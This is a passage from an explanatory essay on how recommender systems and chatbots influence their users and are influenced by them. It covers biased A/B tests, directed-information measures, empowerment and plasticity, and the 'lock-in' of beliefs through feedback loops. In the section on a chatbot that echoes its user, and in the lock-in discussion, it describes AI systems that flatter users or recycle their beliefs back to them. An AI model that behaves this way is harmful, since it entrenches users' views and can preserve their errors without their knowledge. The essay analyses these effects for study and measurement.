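| 50% | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.833 | – | – |

When half the users get the push, the average leaning rises by 0.42. The system follows and leans 0.33 further for everybody, which moves each user by 0.17. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes this shared movement, so the trial measures the open-loop effect of 0.5, however long it runs and however many users it includes. If the developer then releases the change to everyone, the average leaning will rise by 0.83.

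### Tests that contaminate each other

Companies compare algorithms in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. The company wants to know the total treatment effect, which is the difference between a world in which everyone has the new algorithm and one in which everyone has the old one, with each algorithm learning only from the data it would produce in its own world. This effect includes feedback between an algorithm and its users, which the test should preserve, but not feedback from one algorithm to the other. Often, though, both versions keep learning from a common pool of data during the test, so each influences the other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

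In many cases, one algorithm benefits from the other's exploration. When one version recommends new videos, the resulting data shows which ones people like, and the other version then recommends those without having risked showing videos people don't like. Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items and found that, in the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated an algorithm's success nearly tenfold.

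They also found signs of the problem in a test on a real recommender with millions of users. Some countries got a new algorithm that promoted recently published content, while others kept the old one. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, viewers engaged more with recent content where their tastes were more similar to those of viewers in the countries that got the new one. This is consistent with data leaking from one group to the other, though the researchers caution that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

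The simplest remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users. In the two-equation model, the users with the push then move by 0.83 and the others don't move, so the difference is exactly the closed-loop effect. Real algorithms, however, get worse with less data, and one version may get worse than the other, which adds a new error. Brennan and colleagues also examine splitting the items between the two versions, which leaves each with less to recommend, and assigning whole groups of similar users to the same version. Grouping reduces contamination without leaving either version short of data, but it makes the estimates less precise and works less well the more the groups overlap.

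Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes weighted training, in which both versions learn from all the data but each gives more weight to the data it would have produced itself. A separate model estimates the probability that a given recommendation came from the new version. The recommendation's weight in training the new version is this probability divided by the share of users who have that version. If half of users have the new version, and it makes a certain recommendation three times as often as the old one, the probability is 0.75. The recommendation then counts 1.5 times in training the new version and 0.5 times in training the old one. A recommendation that both versions make equally often counts once in each.

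Si compared the methods on a simulated video platform with 1.28 million users. The new algorithm put slightly less weight on whether viewers would finish a video, which favours long videos over short ones. The table shows results for the share of recommended videos that were short. The average error and the spread come from 100 simulated tests. The false alarms come from another 100 tests that compared an algorithm with itself, where a sound method would report a difference about 5% of the time.

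| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Spread between tests (percentage points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions learn from pooled data | +1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining during the test | +1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data for each version | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted training | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

A test without retraining roughly measures the open-loop effect, and here it missed the full effect by 1.1 points. Pooling the data produced an even larger error. Each method gave nearly the same estimate every time, so repeating the test would have made a company more confident in the wrong result.

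The two remedies were right on average but unreliable in any single test. With separate data, the usual statistical formula put the spread at 0.1 points when it was 1.5, which explains why nearly every comparison of an algorithm with itself falsely showed a difference. When only 20% of users had the new version, the average error with separate data grew to 1.9 points, while the error with weighted training stayed at 0.2.

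Both remedies require a company to train two models, which is expensive when the models are large. Brennan and colleagues add that the probabilities needed for weighted training may be hard to estimate.

### When nobody has changed anything

None of this refutes the view that influence is the effect of a deliberate change, because the total treatment effect is itself the effect of a deliberate change, one that reaches everyone and stays in place. Defenders of the view can accept either 0.83 or 0.5, provided they state how many people got the change and for how long. The definition of performative power doesn't specify how long after the firm's action to measure z_f(u).

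Influence is harder to divide up when nobody has pushed the loop. In the first row of the earlier table of resting points, the person's leaning is 1.67. Switching the system off is also a deliberate change, and it would bring the person back to 1, so the system's influence is 0.67. But the system leans only because it follows the person. Changing the person's initial leaning from 1 to 0 would make both settle at 0, so by the same measure the person's influence is the whole 1.67. Both effects are correct, but they add up to 2.33, which is more than the leaning they are supposed to explain. A developer deciding whether to switch the system off needs only the 0.67. However, adding up the effects of interventions cannot show how much of the leaning is due to the person and how much to the system.

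## Second view: influence can be measured separately in each direction

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, criticised his fellow sociologists for treating power as an attribute of a person, much like height. He located it in the relation between two parties instead. If A depends on B for something A wants, B can grant it or refuse it, and can therefore get A to do things that A would otherwise resist. Emerson wrote this as a pair of equations:

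power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

A party depends more on the other if it strongly wants what the other can provide, and less if it can easily get the same thing elsewhere. Since neither equation constrains the other, both parties can have a great deal of power at once. Emerson compared two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, intensely close friends who committed a notorious murder together. Power is balanced in both friendships, but Leopold and Loeb had far more power over each other than casual friends do. A measure of only A's advantage, the difference between the two powers, would be zero for both pairs.

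A person who does all their work with one chatbot depends heavily on the company behind it. The company hardly depends on that person, though it does depend on its users as a group for revenue and perhaps for training data. Emerson expected the weaker party in such a relationship to want less from the stronger one, find alternatives, join a coalition, or make the stronger party value the relationship more. For one chatbot user, switching to a rival chatbot is probably the easiest option.

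Emerson didn't propose a unit of power, because he thought no single measure could suit playmates, nations and loan agencies alike. Information theory has a unit that applies to any two parties who exchange signals.

### Counting influence in bits

In the 1960s the engineer Hans Marko worked out how to measure two parties' influence on each other from a record of their exchange. James Massey gave the measure its present form in 1990. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers have done with it since.

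The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. An event with two possible outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, has an uncertainty, or entropy, of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The uncertainty about an outcome with two possibilities is 1 bit when each has probability 0.5, 0.47 bits when one has probability 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain. The *mutual information* between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It has no direction, so a chatbot's words reduce the uncertainty about the user's words by exactly as much as the user's words reduce the uncertainty about the chatbot's.

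*Directed information* adds a direction by using the order of events. Suppose X and Y take turns, with X's first statement X₁ followed by Y₁, then X₂, Y₂ and so on up to Yₙ. The directed information from X to Y is

I(X → Y) = sum over i = 1 … n of [ H(Yᵢ | Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁) − H(Yᵢ | Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁, X₁ … Xᵢ) ]

Here H(Yᵢ | Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁) is the uncertainty about Y's next statement for a listener who has heard only Y's earlier ones. H(Yᵢ | Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁, X₁ … Xᵢ) is the uncertainty left for a listener who has also heard everything X has said so far. The difference counts as X's influence, because it is what X's words add to the prediction beyond what Y's own past provides.

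Marko noticed, and Massey later formalised, that the two directions obey a conservation law:

I(X; Y) = I(X → Y) + I(Y → X)

The left side is the mutual information between the two complete sequences, and I(Y → X) counts only what Y said before each of X's statements. The shared information is therefore the sum of the flows in each direction, whereas the effects of interventions didn't add up in this way. The flows, measured in bits, show how well one party's statements predict the other's, not how far either party's leaning has moved.

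Dividing influence between the two directions requires knowing which side acted first. A daily log might record which videos a feed displayed and which ones a viewer clicked, but not the order within the day. For such data, Tsur and colleagues give a version of the law with an extra term for exchange in the same moment, which belongs to neither direction.

Marko tried his measure on the behaviour of two monkeys. He distinguished influence from *free information*, the uncertainty about a monkey's next action that remains once both monkeys' past actions are known. In the pattern he called "dictator", one monkey produced more free information and had more influence than the other. In the pattern he called "hero", the two produced about equal amounts of free information, but one still had more influence.

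### What a record of fluctuations can reveal

In the two-equation model, readings at rest could not reveal whether the person followed the system, the system followed the person, or both. Directed information can, provided both sides fluctuate. Suppose the person's own leaning h0 and the developer's push *u* vary at random from round to round, independently, by equal amounts and in a bell curve. The flow per round is then

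system to person: ½ log₂ (1 + a²)

person to system: ½ log₂ (1 + b²)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, this gives 0.16 bits from the system to the person and 0.36 bits from the person to the system. If only the system responds, *a* is zero and so is the flow to the person, and if only the person responds, the flow to the system is zero. The best argument for this approach is that an observer with a long enough record can tell the three cases apart without intervening. In a linear model like this one, the method is equivalent to Granger causality, which economists use to test whether one series helps predict a second beyond what the second's own past predicts.

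Directed information can also detect influence that an average conceals. Suppose half the users hold one opinion and half the other. A chatbot tells each user, at random, to keep their opinion or to switch, and everyone obeys. An experimenter who made the chatbot tell everyone to switch would still find each opinion held by half the users, so the average effect on opinions would be zero. The directed information from the chatbot to the user is a full bit. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use a case with this structure to argue that average effects are an inadequate measure of causal strength. (An experimenter who counted switches instead of opinions would notice the influence, but would have to think of counting them.)

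*Information Flows?* (2015) argues against reading such quantities as information that one party has transferred to another. In the example, neither the chatbot's instruction nor the user's previous opinion helps predict the user's next opinion on its own, but together they determine it. The conservation law assigns the whole bit to the chatbot, although we could just as well attribute it to both.

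### Empowerment and plasticity

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) treats the two flows as properties of an agent. An agent here is anything that receives observations and responds with actions, and its environment receives those actions and responds with observations. *Empowerment*, a concept that dates from 2005, is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, which the paper defines as the directed information from actions to observations. *Plasticity* is how much the agent's observations influence its actions, defined as the directed information from observations to actions. The paper also extends Massey's formula so that it can compare any two stretches of time.

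An agent and an environment differ only in name in these definitions, because each maps the history so far to its next signal. If we treat a chatbot as the agent, the user is its environment, and the chatbot's actions are the user's observations. The chatbot's empowerment therefore equals the user's plasticity, and the user's empowerment equals the chatbot's plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can place, and the more her play can influence Bob's.

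This result has the same form as Emerson's equations, with plasticity in place of dependence. But Emerson claimed that power arises because people give in to those who control what they want. The mirror result follows from the definitions alone and would hold for any two devices that exchange signals.

The two theories also differ on whether both parties can be powerful at once. Emerson's sets no limit on how much each can depend on the other. Abel and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same interval. The two flows add up, by the conservation law, to the information that actions and observations share, which cannot exceed what either the actions or the observations could carry. Suppose a user and a chatbot each send ten yes-or-no messages. Each side's messages carry at most 10 bits, so if 7 bits flow from the user to the chatbot, at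 most 3 can flow back.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the light is on or off at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can respond to the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and learns something from it.

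The limit applies only to flows over the same interval, because the conservation law divides up what the two sides share during that interval. Suppose the user and the chatbot each send ten yes-or-no messages on Monday and ten more on Tuesday. All 10 bits could flow from the user to the chatbot on Monday and all 10 could flow back on Tuesday, so both flows would reach their daily maximum. The theorem still holds, because the limit over the two days together is 20 bits. A company that deploys a fixed model for months and then retrains it on its users' words alternates in roughly this way. To measure how those words affect the model, researchers could replace its replies in the formula with its parameters, which Abel and colleagues allow.

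The limit is probably too loose to matter in real conversations. A 100-word message drawn from a 50,000-word vocabulary could in principle carry about 1,560 bits, so both sides could influence each other a good deal before coming near the limit.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) begins to work out how an agent could maximise its plasticity. A Bellman equation, a standard tool for planning ahead, sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In this paper's equation, the reward is the information that the new state provides about the agent's next action, given the previous state and action. In a test with two states and two actions, the resulting agent reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and zero empowerment. In a larger test, the agent chose a room where every move took it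 to a random spot over a room where it could move as it liked.

Lucas and Precup call this work preliminary and acknowledge that their equation doesn't fully match directed information, because policies with equal value in the equation can differ in total plasticity. But the choice of room follows from the definition. Random events give an agent plenty to react to, so it can be highly plastic without learning anything useful.

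### A chatbot that echoes its user

Directed information works especially poorly for a chatbot that agrees with its user. Suppose a user states one of two opinions at random, and the chatbot repeats it 90% of the time. The user then adopts the chatbot's answer 80% of the time and chooses the other opinion otherwise.

Before the user speaks, the chatbot's answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. After the user speaks, this falls to H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so 0.53 bits flow from the user to the chatbot.

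The flow in the other direction, from the chatbot to the user, is the amount by which hearing the chatbot's answer reduces a listener's uncertainty about what the user will say next. Suppose a listener has heard only the user's initial opinion. The user will repeat it with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the listener's uncertainty is H(0.74), or 0.827 bits. A listener who has also heard the chatbot's answer has an uncertainty of H(0.8), or 0.722 bits. The difference is about 0.10 bits.

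The other rows of this table show the results of the same calculation for a chatbot that answers at random and for one that always agrees. The last column shows the effect of forcing the chatbot to state one opinion instead of the other.

| How often the chatbot repeats the user's opinion | User to chatbot (bits) | Chatbot to user (bits) | Effect of forcing the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
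| 50% (random answers) | 0 | 0.28 | 60 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 60 percentage points |
| 100% (perfect echo) | 1 | 0 | 60 percentage points |

In every row, the user adopts the chatbot's stated opinion 80% of the time and the opposite opinion 20% of the time. Forcing the chatbot to switch its answer therefore always changes the user's chance of holding a given opinion by 60 percentage points. Yet the measured flow from the chatbot to the user falls from 0.28 bits to zero as the chatbot becomes more agreeable, because its answer adds less information to what the user has already said.

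If the chatbot echoes the user perfectly, the record is the same as for a user who ignores the chatbot and keeps an opinion 80% of the time. But suppose that without the chatbot, this user would have reconsidered and ended up with either opinion equally often. The echo has then raised the chance of keeping the first opinion from 50% to 80%, and directed information attributes none of that increase to the chatbot. It can therefore miss reinforcement by flattery, and it misses more when the chatbot flatters more consistently. This is the opposite of the error with Dahl's chameleon, which appeared to have influence but had none.

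Janzing and colleagues describe the same failure in two series that copy each other perfectly. Each series' own past is enough to predict its next value, so directed information is zero in both directions, even though each series completely determines the other. The problem can also occur when the copying is imperfect. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) gives an example in which two processes repeatedly swap values with a little noise, and the directed information per step approaches zero as the noise does.

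Janzing and colleagues propose measuring a causal link by the difference that cutting it would make. For the echo example, their postulates give 0.28 bits from the chatbot to the user in every row, which fits the constant effect of 60 points. But using their measure requires a diagram of what causes what, including whether the user's second opinion depends directly on the first. If the chatbot always agrees, we can't tell from records of its conversations whether it does. Someone has to make the chatbot disagree now and then, which is the kind of deliberate change that the first view relies on.

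### Influence without surprise

The perfect echo is one example of a deterministic environment, in which the agent's past actions fix the next observation. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent has zero plasticity in every such environment. A chatbot that always picked its most probable next word would come close to being one. Its user's plasticity would be zero however persuasive its arguments were, because the user's earlier messages would already determine every reply. The measured plasticity would also depend on how much detail a researcher recorded. If the researcher recorded each message only as "for" or "against", the result might still be positive, because the user's recorded opinions wouldn't fully determine the chatbot's.

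The two-equation model has the same problem. If h0 and *u* are constant, nothing varies once the loop has settled, so both flows are zero, even though the loop has moved the person from 1 to 1.67. If *u* fluctuates, but only half as strongly as before, the flow to the person drops from 0.16 bits to 0.04, though the person is just as responsive. Directed information therefore depends on both the person's responsiveness and the system's unpredictability.

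Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on an agent's beliefs or memories instead of on its actions. An agent that remembers only its last five observations may find even a deterministic environment unpredictable. This approach seems promising for human users, who don't remember everything they have typed, but it requires access to what they do remember.

Rare influence is also easy to overlook. If a chatbot stays neutral in 999 conversations out of 1,000 and, in the other one, settles a choice the user would otherwise have made by tossing a coin, the directed information is about 0.001 bits per conversation. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* uses a similar case to argue for measuring influence event by event, because an average gives little weight to rare events, however strong their effect.

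### Hidden causes

Directed information can also indicate influence where there is none. Suppose a news story changes what a chatbot with web search tells people today, and changes what those people believe tomorrow. The chatbot's words then help predict the users' opinions, even if nobody paid attention to the chatbot. Tsur and colleagues give the formula for conditioning on a shared cause like this as well as on the users' own past, but researchers can use it only if they have a record of that cause.

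*Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) demonstrates the danger with two simulated systems. It uses transfer entropy, which is closely related to directed information but uses only a limited number of past steps. In both systems, transfer entropy suggested that X influenced Y and not the reverse. Intervening on X confirmed this in one system. In the other, the intervention affected Y only over much shorter times than transfer entropy implied, because at longer times an unobserved third variable was driving both X and Y.

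In his online notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts that such measures capture causality at all, because they seem to ignore hidden common causes. He adds that a paper connecting directed information with causal diagrams has made him less confident in this opinion.

Even without hidden causes, influence in each direction is hard to estimate. Each step of the formula conditions on the whole history so far, and few conversations share the same history. Most estimation methods also assume that the statistical pattern of the exchange stays the same over time, which is doubtful when a company keeps retraining the model and people are still learning how to use it.

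### Potential influence and harm

Abel and colleagues define plasticity as a maximum over a set of possible environments, and empowerment as a maximum over a set of possible agents. If the set has only one member, these quantities measure the influence that actually occurs. With larger sets, they measure potential influence, as do performative power and Emerson's definition of power. In the echo example, the maximum influence any chatbot could have on the user is 0.28 bits, whatever the deployed chatbot does, so a perfect echo would not hide the user's susceptibility. But measuring that potential requires finding out how the user would react to chatbots that nobody has deployed.

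Potential influence in the two directions also can't be added to give the total the two sides share, which was the appeal of using two numbers. A chatbot that answers at random sends the user 0.28 bits, and one that perfectly echoes the user takes in 1 bit. Each is the maximum for its direction, but no chatbot can reach both. The maximums add up to 1.28 bits, while the two sides can share at most 1 bit because the chatbot gives only one two-valued answer.

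Whether to measure potential or actual influence depends on the purpose. A regulator worried about what a company could do with a chatbot needs to measure potential influence. A researcher who wants to explain why a group of users changed their minds last year needs to measure the influence that occurred, and a user's susceptibility to some other chatbot isn't evidence of that.

Neither version measures whether the influence is harmful. Tsur and colleagues note that directed information depends on the probabilities of combinations of signals, not on the signals' values. If the chatbot in the example contradicted the user 90% of the time instead of agreeing, the flows would still be 0.53 and 0.10 bits, and forcing its answer would still shift the user's choice by 60 points. But 74% of users would keep their original opinion with the chatbot that agrees, and only 26% with the one that contradicts.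 Which chatbot does more harm depends on whether the users were right to begin with.

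## Third view: only the loop as a whole can be measured

If the developer in the two-equation model leaves the system alone, a person who starts with a leaning of 1 ends up at 1/(1 − a × b). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, this is 1.67. Swapping a and b gives the same result, because the formula depends only on their product, the loop gain.

Another person might move by only 0.1 for each unit of the system's leaning, but use a system that leans 9 units for each unit of the person's own leaning. In a persuasion trial, this person would appear one-fifth as susceptible as the first. But the loop gain is 0.9, so the same initial leaning grows to 10. Measuring only one direction can therefore rank two loops in the wrong order, which is the best argument for measuring the loop as a whole.

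The loop's gain is the product of *a* and *b*, but an observer who knows neither can still estimate it by following the loop through a few rounds of retraining, as in Hardt's method for forecasts.

### The coevolution programme

Pedreschi and colleagues want to make this kind of tracking the basis of a new field. They write that people and technology have always shaped each other, but that recommender systems are more pervasive and persuasive than earlier media. These systems also record what they suggest and what people choose, and companies can retrain them quickly with little human oversight.

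Some effects of AI systems appear only when many people use them. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers from congested highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. A trial with a few drivers would probably have found that the detour saved time. An online shop's recommender can widen the range of products each customer buys while narrowing the range that customers buy overall, because it steers them all towards the same products.

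Pedreschi and colleagues accept that experiments can establish whether recommendations affect choices, but they complain that few studies track how those choices affect the next model. The available data typically show what users chose at one moment, but not what the platform had just recommended or how often it retrained its model. Researchers have therefore used real data mainly to check theoretical models of the loop.

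To study the loop itself, researchers would need records from every round of the recommendations, the users' reactions, and how the platform retrained its model on those reactions. They could then measure, for example, the variety of products people buy after each retraining. Platforms hold most of this information. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, might open some of it to approved researchers, though Pedreschi and colleagues found it unclear how this would work. They also propose software interfaces that would let outsiders change a recommender's settings or set up control groups.

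These records would let researchers estimate each direction of influence separately, so the programme doesn't really support the claim that only the whole loop is measurable. Its founders ask for studies of causation in both directions. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the coevolution paper, goes somewhat further. It treats the whole ecosystem of users, institutions, data and models as the relevant unit, and points out that systems on this scale often leave no untreated control group. This is a serious problem for the view that influence is the effect of a deliberate change, since there may be nobody to compare the users with. But the paper also calls for controlled experiments.

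### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* how the product of the two influences could affect a population's beliefs. They use *lock-in* to mean the lasting entrenchment of a belief, so that contrary evidence no longer shifts it. They suspect that chatbots can cause it by learning beliefs from their users and repeating them back.

In their model, N agents, one chatbot and its N − 1 users, try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every agent makes a measurement with some random error and adds it to a private record. The confidence an agent should have in an estimate is the estimate's *precision*, or one divided by its variance. If one measurement has a precision of 1, a private record of *t* measurements has a precision of *t*.

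Agents also learn from each other. The correct way to combine independent estimates is to add up their precisions and weight each estimate by its own. An agent who doesn't fully trust another can discount that agent's precision first, which gives

q_i(t+1) = p_i(t+1) + sum over j of w_ij · q_j(t)

Here p_i is the precision of agent *i*'s private record, q_i is the precision of *i*'s combined belief, and w_ij is *i*'s trust in *j*. A trust of 0 means that *i* ignores *j*, and a trust of 1 means that *i* takes *j*'s stated confidence at face value. Agents see each other's combined beliefs but not the private records behind them.

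The trust values form a matrix. For one model and three users it looks like this, with a row for each listener:

| Listener | Trust in model | Trust in user 1 | Trust in user 2 | Trust in user 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| User 1 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value λ1 is how strongly the model learns from each user, and λ2 is how much each user trusts the model. The remaining entries are zero because the users don't talk to each other.

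Suppose there are 100 users, both kinds of trust are 0.1, and one user makes a measurement worth 1 unit of precision. The model adds 0.1 units to its belief and passes the result on to all the users, who each add 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 units. The user who made the measurement also adds this amount, counting the same evidence twice because they treat the model as an independent source. At its next update, the model receives these additions from all 100 users and adds 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 units, as much as the first time.

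Each trip round the loop thus multiplies the weight of a piece of evidence by the number of users and both kinds of trust. The threshold is

(N − 1) · λ1 · λ2 = 1

The left side is the loop gain. Evidence grows at each step by a factor of the trust matrix's largest eigenvalue, √((N − 1)·λ1·λ2), and one round trip takes two steps.

Below the threshold, the echoes of each measurement fade, new measurements eventually outweigh them, and beliefs converge to the truth. At exactly 1, beliefs still converge to the truth, but the agents become overconfident. Above 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially while each private record grows by only one unit per round, so new measurements can never correct the early errors. If trust in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.11, the gain is 1.21. It follows from the formulas that the first ten rounds of measurements then keep about 61% of the weight in users'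 beliefs forever. (The theorem as printed refers to the average of each agent's private record, which always converges to the truth, but the proof concerns the combined belief.)

Measuring trust in only one direction gives little information about whether a population has reached the threshold, a gain of 1. If 100 users trust the model completely, the gain is 1 when the model gives each of them a weight of 0.01, and zero when it learns nothing from them. With a million users, trust of 0.001 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the model gave each user a weight of one divided by the number of users, the gain would equal λ2, people's trust in the model, and could exceed 1 only if people trusted the model more than themselves.

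### How wrong a locked-in belief would be

Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs above the threshold almost never settle on the exact truth, but the remaining error can be small. In the example with trust of 0.11, their formulas imply that the lasting error is typically about 3% of the error in one measurement, because the errors of 100 independent users largely cancel out before the belief hardens. A user working alone would need more than 1,200 measurements to do better.

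Lock-in would do more harm if early evidence misled everyone in the same direction and better evidence came later, as could happen if everybody had read the same mistaken medical study. The loop would then preserve the mistake. The model excludes this case by assuming that measurement errors are independent.

The result also depends on people treating the chatbot as an independent source. If each side passed on only evidence the other had not heard, nobody would count anything twice, and more trust would improve everyone's estimates. Mutual influence alone is therefore not enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues think the assumption is realistic because users often see chatbots as objective third parties, and because developers train on users' preferences as though the chatbot had not affected them.

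Qiu and colleagues' agents keep gathering evidence, but nobody checks what is recycled. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and abilities a model acquires independently of people counteract lock-in, but they leave open how strongly. A little checking could matter a great deal near the threshold. If each side discarded 10% of what it heard from the other, a gain of 1.21 would fall to 0.98, below the threshold of 1.

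People might also lose trust in a chatbot that is confidently wrong. Qiu and colleagues extend the proof to cases where trust changes, but only if the change is slow and the gain always stays above 1 by some margin.

### A simulation with language models

To see how lock-in might happen in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model from OpenAI, play 100 people and an authority whom they consulted. The authority had no knowledge of its own about the topic beyond what the model brought to the role, and it formed its view from the 100 agents' statements. The agents took their initial beliefs from Reddit, where users had debated four questions:

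- whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election
- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether *Citizens United*, a court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring

Another model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the agents lost most of their diversity and converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, for example, they started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended clustered around 0.9.

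The instructions probably contributed to this. They told agents that the authority had expertise, forbade them to call the issue complex and required them to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, which made it hard to settle on a middle position. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation shows that their beliefs converged but not whether those beliefs would resist correction. Qiu and colleagues say they would like to see this limitation addressed.

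Language models may also be poor substitutes for people here. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their stance more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. They did badly when they had to invent the initial stances themselves. Qiu and colleagues avoided that problem by starting from real posts, but their agents' stances may still not have changed as people's would.

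### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models. The version they used contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated.

Since they could not observe beliefs directly, they measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages. They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main score is close to 1 if two concepts picked at random usually have nothing in common, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The main analysis covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion, about 2.5% of the total.

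Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Many things could cause such trends, so it is more informative to test whether the trends changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. Qiu and colleagues did this with a *regression kink design*, which checks whether a trend's slope changes abruptly at a known date. Most other influences on users change gradually, so an abrupt change on the day of the switch suggests that the switch caused it.

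The data allowed this test for one GPT-4 update and two GPT-3.5 updates. On the main score, diversity turned downwards at all three. But the result for the later GPT-3.5 update was fragile, because only two of six diversity measures showed a statistically significant fall and one pointed to a rise.

A new version might also attract different users, which would change the average even if no individual user changed. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users individually and controlled for time, language and other factors. All six estimates of an update's effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main score was not (p = 0.07, from 181 users). The researchers call their findings early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why diversity drops after updates.

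Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but later studies of chat logs bear on the result. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals hardly changed their habits. The user population changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers differed from earlier users. They also compared Copilot with a larger edition of WildChat and concluded that WildChat greatly over-represents expert users. These findings cast doubt on Qiu and colleagues' statement that the data are free of self-selection. They also make the individual estimates more important than the averages, although Qiu and colleagues' evidence is weakest for the individual estimates.

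*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found in the logs of 7,955 users that people settle early into fixed ways of writing to a chatbot. These habits could reduce diversity without any change in belief. They wouldn't by themselves explain a sudden change in the trend when a model is updated, but the paper also found that users' expressions shift when the model changes.

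Even a solid kink would show only that replacing one version with another changed what users wrote. New versions differ in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, such as in the length of their answers or what they refuse to discuss. The design therefore estimates a one-way effect of the model on people, and the loop is still inferred. To test the loop, researchers would have to vary what a model learns from its users and measure how people respond. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, or that outsiders use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers, much as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with search results.

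### Adding up evidence or averaging opinions

Whether beliefs can reinforce themselves without limit depends on how people combine them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a similar loop in which everyone gets some initial information and then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of other people's beliefs and the AI's output. The AI averages its previous output with people's current beliefs. Because the weights sum to one, repeating a belief cannot make it stronger, and everyone eventually agrees regardless of the amount of trust. In the lock-in model, people add evidence rather than average it, so hearing the same opinion from 100 people can count 100 times.

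The consensus can still be poor, because the loop may give some people's information too much weight. Acemoglu and colleagues modeled a majority and a minority whose members mostly talk within their own group, and found a threshold in how fast the AI is retrained. Above it, virtually no way of weighting the training data is better than having no AI under every condition they consider, while below it some weightings are. Separate AI systems, each trained on the group that knows most about a topic, improved learning on every topic in their model.

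Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, include the checking that the lock-in model leaves out. They follow the average error in society, *e*, and the error in the AI's output, *q*:

e(t+1) = m · e(t) + b · q(t)

q(t+1) = γ · q(t) + (1 − γ) · e(t)

with m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ). Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, α is how much people amplify each other's errors, δ is the share of errors that checking removes, and κ is the share of the AI's errors that a regulator filters out before they spread. The weight of old data in retraining is γ.

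Errors die out if m + b is less than 1. The retraining weight γ is not in this condition, so in this model slower retraining delays a runaway but can't prevent it. Acemoglu and colleagues found that speed matters, but they were measuring a different outcome, the quality of a consensus that always forms.

### Who is responsible, and where to intervene

Suppose people in Bos and Bosi's model get 30% of their information from AI, amplify each other's errors by a factor of 1.3, and remove 10% of errors by checking, with no filter. Then *m* is 0.82 and *b* is 0.27. They add up to 1.09, so errors grow. That total doesn't reveal whose fault this is, because several changes would each stop the growth:

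| Change | Value that must be below 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.09 |
| People check twice as much (20%) | 0.97 |
| A regulator filters out a third of the AI's errors | just under 1 |
| The company stops retraining, so the AI's error stays constant | 0.82 |
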